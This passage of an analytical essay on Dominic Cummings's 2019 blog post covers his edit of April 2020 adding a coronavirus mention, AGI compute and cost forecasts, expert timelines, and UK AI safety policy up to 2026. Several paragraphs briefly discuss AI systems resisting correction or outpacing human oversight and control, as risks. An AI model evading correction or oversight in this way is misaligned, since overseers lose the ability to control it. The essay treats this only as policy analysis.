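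Cummings himself adds the risk of break-ins. He proposes giving a "red team", a group hired to attack a system to expose its weaknesses, less than £1 million and no rules, so that it could even set a honey trap for the head of security. He predicts that it would get into Britain's most secure laboratories and come out with material that could kill millions. He has no evidence for this, and fairly calls it "a hypothesis that should be tested". This is a different danger from Klotz's, because finding corruptible guards won't prevent accidents such as a tired researcher dropping a plate.

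Cummings is more persuasive on how governments respond to security tests. By his account, red teams warned the American government about security at the airports that the 9/11 hijackers later used, but officials demoted the people who had written the reports and closed the team down. He suspects that no British minister had even asked whether anyone had seriously tested the country's laboratories.

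### The edit of April 2020

On 25 May 2020 Cummings held a press conference in the Downing Street garden to explain why he had driven 260 miles to his father's property in Durham during the coronavirus lockdown. He said he had warned about pandemics for years and had written in 2019 about "the possible threat of coronaviruses and the urgent need for planning". Islam (2020), in *Coronavirus*, explains that the claim about coronaviruses mattered because scientists involved in Britain's pandemic planning said the plans had relied too much on models of influenza, for which treatments and vaccines already existed. An adviser who had specifically foreseen a coronavirus would have had reason to question those plans early.

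The data scientist Jens Wiechers was the first to point out on social media that the blog's only mention of a coronavirus was new. The evidence came from the Wayback Machine, a public archive that stores dated copies of web pages. Online Journalism Blog's *How Wayback Machine and a sitemap file was used to factcheck Dominic* (2020) describes the method. A search of the blog for "coronavirus" led to the bio-lab post. The archive's copy from October 2019 did not contain the word, but the copy from 3 May 2020 did. The archive can also display two copies side by side with the new words highlighted. Yasseri (2020), in *Dominic Cummings*, used copies closer together in time to narrow the date of the change to between 11 and 15 April.

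The blog's sitemap, a file that lists its pages for search engines, showed that the post was last modified on 14 April 2020 at 20:55 UTC, or 21:55 in Britain. A sitemap records only the time of the latest change to a page, not what changed, so someone could have added the passage at any point between the archive's copy of 11 April and that evening. The most likely date is 14 April, which was also the day Cummings returned to work in Downing Street.

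The new passage replaces the words "an example" with a little over 100 words from Klotz's article. It describes incomplete inactivation, in which a laboratory tries to kill a pathogen, fails, and then handles it as if it were harmless. Klotz took the examples from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The first is an American military laboratory that sent out live anthrax by mistake. GAO later counted 575 shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015. In the second, two researchers in China caught SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, from samples that still contained live virus. They infected others, and one person died in 2004. The passage ends with three releases of Ebola and Marburg viruses into less secure laboratories.

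These mistakes were part of a wider problem. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) identified 21 cases of incomplete inactivation in the United States between 2003 and 2015, of which the regulator had initially recognised only ten. Nobody knew the true total, because the reporting forms had no question about such cases. The passage therefore strengthens the post's argument about laboratories, and quoting it in 2019 would have been sensible.

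Part of the addition may have had an editorial reason. The added text, as quoted in Full Fact's *A 2019 Dominic Cummings blog post was recently edited to explicitly mention* (2020), stops just before a sentence in the post about "a fourth release" in 2014. If that sentence was in the original post, readers would have wondered what the first three were. But the added text covers those three, which involved Ebola and Marburg, in a single sentence, so this would not explain why the anthrax and SARS cases were added too.

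### The defence from No 10

Manavis reported that Downing Street confirmed the edit on 26 May. A source there also told Islam that the original post had linked to Klotz's article, which did discuss coronaviruses. That is true but a weak defence. According to The Independent's *Coronavirus* (2020), which carried a PA news agency investigation, Klotz mentions a coronavirus only once, in the sentence about the two researchers in China. Cummings quoted much of the article in 2019 but left that sentence out.

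The first half of his claim is much better supported. PA found the word "pandemic" 15 times on his blog, and the bio-lab post was plainly a warning about one. He had also discussed the mathematics of epidemics in a long essay in 2013. But PA found no reference to coronaviruses or SARS in anything he had published before 2020. Even the edited post does not support what he said in the garden, because its only mention of a coronavirus is a quotation from Klotz about a laboratory accident. As Islam pointed out, the post was about keeping viruses inside laboratories. It says almost nothing about how a government should plan for an outbreak.

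No 10's reported reply did not explain why the passage was added. Given the date and the subject, it is hard to believe that the pandemic had nothing to do with it, but the edit alone doesn't prove that Cummings was already preparing to cite the post, as he did six weeks later. He can fairly be criticised for telling the public that he had written something in 2019 that he had not. The Green Party's *Jonathan Bartley calls for investigation into potential breach of special advisers’ code* (2020) reports that its co-leader asked the head of the civil service whether the edit had broken the rules for political advisers.

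A year later, at a parliamentary hearing on 26 May 2021, the committee chairman Greg Clark repeated the claim to Cummings (House of Commons, *Oral evidence*, 2021). Clark then quoted the blog's warning of a pandemic that could kill "on a vast scale", though that sentence is Klotz's. Cummings replied that he, "like many people, had talked about this before". Neither mentioned the edit in that exchange.

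Cummings told the committee that on 25 January 2020, two days after China sealed off Wuhan, he texted the health secretary, Matt Hancock, to ask how well the government had prepared for "something terrible like Ebola or a flu pandemic". Hancock replied that there were full plans, regularly rehearsed and updated. Cummings said he should have pressed further. He was running red teams on many other parts of government at the time, but not on this one. He said that if he had brought in outside experts for a single Saturday to review the documents, they would have found out much earlier that the assurances were "basically completely hollow". No 10 did not discover this until late February.

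## AGI: spending, timing and the safety dilemma

Cummings could cite past accidents to support his warnings about missiles and laboratories. AGI did not exist in 2019, so he relied on trends and forecasts to discuss its risks. OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012. In *On the referendum #31*, Cummings asks what would happen if a country spent 1 to 10% of its GDP on pushing such trends further.

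Doubling every three and a half months means growing tenfold in just under a year. Cummings also notes that calculation gets about ten times cheaper every five years, which offsets only a little of that growth. Together these figures imply that the cost of the largest run rises tenfold about every 1.2 years. An analysis he quotes gives a range of 1.1 to 1.4 years. It puts the cost of the largest experiment up to then, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, at about $10 million, and assumes that America would spend at most the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, about 1%. At the time, 1% of GDP was $200 billion, or 20,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero. Costs would have to rise tenfold 4.3 times to reach that ceiling, which would take about five or six years from the date of the post, until 2024 or 2025.

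Cummings thinks the spending ceiling is too low. He says theory and engineering, rather than money, limited the Manhattan Project, and General Groves would have got more money if he had needed it. A country that felt its existence was at stake might spend as America did on defence at the height of the Cold War, five to eight times the ceiling. His history is sound, but at this rate of growth even a ceiling eight times higher would postpone the limit by only 12 to 15 months. His point about engineering also counts against him, because a frightened president could find a trillion dollars faster than factories could make that value of chips.

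The cost of single training runs grew far more slowly than the analysis projected. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4, which the company trained in 2022, cost more than $100 million. That is a tenfold increase in about five years, whereas the projection implied a roughly 10,000-fold increase. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that some runs then under way cost about $1 billion. Companies rarely publish such figures now, but a $200 billion run would use nearly all the money that Google's parent, Alphabet, plans to invest in 2026.

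Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for the year. That is more than 2% of American GDP, a larger share than the Manhattan Project took in wartime, although the companies build all over the world and not everything they build is for AI. The money pays for many training runs and for serving customers, so it isn't comparable with the price of one experiment.

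Known state programmes are much smaller. The Pentagon's $2.3 billion request for Maven and its companion system is less than 0.01% of GDP. Cummings puts China's programme at about $150 billion, but doesn't say over how many years or how much of it is public money. He expected fear of China to drive the largest spending, but so far most of the money has come from companies competing for customers. He foresaw part of this, writing that the big technology companies had very strong incentives to keep the trend going.

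The analysis also compares training runs with the human brain. Its middle estimate is that simulating a brain takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 6 × 10²⁶ operations over an eighteen-year childhood. It projected that the largest runs would reach that total within three and a half years. By outside estimates, they reached it in about 2025, some three years late. Cummings warns that many experts think the brain figure could be a thousand times too low, which would have added only three years if the trend had held. The milestone was not a forecast of AGI, because matching the brain's operations doesn't make a program intelligent.

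### Legg and the physicists

Cummings reports both short and long estimates of when AGI will arrive. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had put the chance of human-level AI at 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Two physicists, whom Cummings ranks among the smartest people he has spoken to, thought AGI would probably need dozens of ideas worthy of a Nobel Prize. They expected the excitement about neural networks to end in a plateau, as earlier enthusiasms in science had, and would rather have bet on AGI taking 50 to 80 years than 20.

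Cummings takes neither side, but warns that experts are often surprised. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, but he flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Both were too pessimistic, but Cummings could also have mentioned an expert who was too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

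Cummings guessed in 2019 that Legg had not lowered his odds of AGI. He still hasn't, and his forecast has barely changed. Digg reported in November 2026 that Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. By minimal AGI he means, roughly, a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can.

The physicists may yet be right about AGI, because 50 years from 2019 is 2069, but the plateau they expected has not arrived. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. AI experts had underestimated that progress, and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting world events, had underestimated it by more. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

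Cummings treats Legg less fairly on extinction. Right after the dates, he quotes Legg as saying "I think human extinction will probably occur". The words come from a 2011 LessWrong interview, in Legg's answer to a question about how likely very bad consequences, including human extinction, would be if people built AI badly. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* shows that his sentence began with "Eventually" and added that technology would likely play a part. Legg then distinguished extinction within a year of human-level AI from extinction within a million years. He said he did not know how likely the first was, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

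Without that context, readers of the post will think Legg expected AGI to kill everyone soon after it arrived. In the same interview, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He also worried that companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. Either remark would have suited the argument of Post #31 better than the shortened quotation Cummings chose.

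### Should AGI research be open or closed?

If AGI might come within a decade, somebody has to decide who may work on it and who may see the work. Cummings's first instinct is to distrust secrecy. He cites the geneticists George Church and Kevin Esvelt, who want to force researchers in their own field to work openly. Small teams working in secret cannot predict the consequences of their experiments, and the people who could warn them don't know about the work. Cummings calls this a "blind search algorithm" and says AGI research works the same way.

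Cummings also cites a pioneer of 3D printing, who argues that the internet's protocols became strong because a large community of outsiders could examine and attack them, while centralised control gives attackers a single target and insiders to corrupt. Cummings thinks the near-misses with nuclear weapons support this argument. He would also "bet a lot" that China and Russia, at least, have hacked DeepMind and similar companies, so he thinks a dangerous breakthrough would leak almost instantly to people who work with spies.

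But open development depends on finding mistakes and fixing them. If Yudkowsky is right that people must align a machine smarter than themselves on the first try, nobody will be able to fix mistakes afterward. Cummings asks, "Are we snookered?!" and offers no technical solution.

There are more than two options, because "open" can mean several things. Internet protocols are public even though the keys that protect each message are private. An AI company could likewise publish its safety methods, test results and accidents while keeping the trained model secret. It could also let outside inspectors into a laboratory that is closed to everyone else. Either measure would help with hidden errors, which are half of Cummings's complaint about secrecy, but would not prevent spying.

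How much a leak matters depends partly on what it costs to train a model. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text-writing program, and Cummings approved. He also noted that a resourceful person could rebuild it for about $100,000, so the delay could not last long. OpenAI released the model in stages, with the full version following that November. A stolen idea is worth much less when a training run costs $1 billion, just as a bomb design is little use without enriched uranium. A stolen model is more dangerous than a stolen idea because running a finished model costs far less than training one.

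The other half of the dilemma also leaves some room to learn from mistakes, because researchers can make them on weaker systems, which people can still switch off, before they build one that could resist correction. That helps only if the lessons carry over to the stronger system. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in November 2026 that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Time is also short. The institute warns in its *Technical primer*, on the use of AI to build AI, that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure what models can do and test safeguards.

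### Cummings's remedy

Cummings thought that reducing the risks from nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI would take a "weird alliance" of technical people, political renegades and the public. Powerful people would have to learn new ways of getting things done. He thought this would happen only if an unusual person or group rose to power, probably in a crisis, or if somebody changed politicians' incentives. He considered the first unreliable and the second very hard. The world would also need a new institution with global reach, since he considered the United Nations "worse than useless" for this. Public opinion would have to overcome political insiders' resistance, helped by the widespread belief that the economy is rigged in favour of elites.

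Cummings said he had an idea for a specific project that might achieve all this and would blog about it separately. It is unclear whether he did. His post on Seeing Rooms, three months later, is the closest match, but it is about helping ministers think and has little to do with winning the world's trust.

Within a year or so of writing this, Cummings had tested part of his first condition himself, as a renegade in Downing Street when the pandemic began. The results were mixed, as the test-and-trace contracts showed. One lasting product was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British version of ARPA that he had pushed for. It later committed £59 million to a programme on AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, which is close to what Omohundro proposed in the paper on Cummings's reading list.

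The second and third parts of the remedy are hard to reconcile. Cummings had just won a referendum by turning public anger against a supranational institution. He doesn't explain how the same anger would win support for a new one with a wider reach.

### AI safety reaches Downing Street

In Post #31 Cummings writes that a tiny number of people take AI safety extremely seriously, and that they have "almost zero overlap with the policy/government world". That was fair in 2019 but stopped being true in 2023. According to New Statesman (2026), Demis Hassabis of DeepMind briefed Rishi Sunak that year on whether AI threatened human existence. Sunak's government set up a taskforce on advanced AI under Ian Hogarth, an investor whose essay on AI nationalism Cummings had recommended in 2019. At the Bletchley Park summit in November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government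 renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

Another of the people responsible, Henry de Zoete, had worked closely with Cummings at the Department for Education and at Vote Leave, according to Trendall (2026), *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. As Sunak's adviser on AI, de Zoete led the work on both the institute and the summit, according to his government biography, *Henry De Zoete*. He now directs the institute. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led governance work at OpenAI and also became the prime minister's AI adviser, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*.

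The overlap continued after the government changed. Starmer abandoned much of what the Conservatives had done but put more resources into the institute, according to *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026). The emphasis did change, however, and Hassabis presented AI to Starmer's cabinet as a solution rather than a problem. By October 2026 the AI minister was making the opposite complaint to Cummings's, according to the headline of PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

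Two months later, on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had taken office in July, sounded more worried than his minister. He told MPs that AI was approaching a point where it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. He relied on a letter from the institute's directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors concluded that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but called this conclusion highly uncertain (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

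Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors. The second and third guardrails amount to the middle course between secrecy and full openness that Cummings overlooked.

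Cummings's remark about overlap is badly out of date, but his doubts about competence are harder to dismiss. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, but announced no power to compel them. The latest Budget's £500 million also has to cover cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. In 2019 Cummings warned of a sudden swing from complacency to panic. Burnham said he didn't want to be alarmist, but he called the speed at which AI had become a political issue since July "unbelievable".

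### His views since 2023

In his 2023 newsletter Cummings was still complaining mainly about No 10, but by November 2024 he was also arguing about strategy. In a conversation at Oxford that City Journal published, the physicist Shivaji Sondhi asked him about a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner wanted America to race ahead of China, gain a lead of perhaps two years in superintelligent systems and then negotiate from strength.

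Cummings said China would never wait for that. If its leaders believed America was about to make all their weapons obsolete, they would "take extreme measures to stop it". He compared the danger to 1914 and the Cuban missile crisis, but with decisions made in 20 minutes and neither side sure whether the other still controlled its own AI. He also doubted America could run such a project, because people like Groves now build private companies. In 2019 he had described a race as likely and estimated what it might cost. Now he wanted America to avoid one, and to be clearer with China about Taiwan. He didn't say what America should do if China raced anyway, which is the main worry of people who agree with Aschenbrenner.

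In *#1 AI models, power, politics, and performance* (April 2026), Cummings described experiments on how models trained on Bismarck's diplomacy would assess modern problems of war and peace. His longest recent statement, *AI and power* (30 October 2026), followed a trip to San Francisco. In it he no longer hesitates between Legg's view and the physicists'. He cites OpenAI's solution of the famous Navier–Stokes problem and says that machines now generate better ideas than people do in mathematics, physics and computer science. He also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said nearly the opposite of what the physicists had told Cummings. Sutskever said in 2018 that the ideas for neural networks already existed, but researchers had lacked data, compute and the conviction that combining them would work.

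Cummings calls his views "highly incoherent" and says he sympathises with people who are hostile to each other. He expects AI to be more destructive than optimists think, but believes attempts by the "old regimes" to regulate it will generally do more harm than good. He hopes AI will hasten the end of those regimes, which he thinks are leading their countries towards violence and war.

This is consistent with his low opinion of governments in 2019, when he already wanted different people in power and a new institution. But the order of events now matters much more, because if existing governments shouldn't regulate AI, somebody has to replace them before the dangerous systems arrive. On Legg's estimate, that may leave only a year or so. Replacing several governments in that time would also add to the confusion over who is in control, which Cummings warned in 2024 could start a war.
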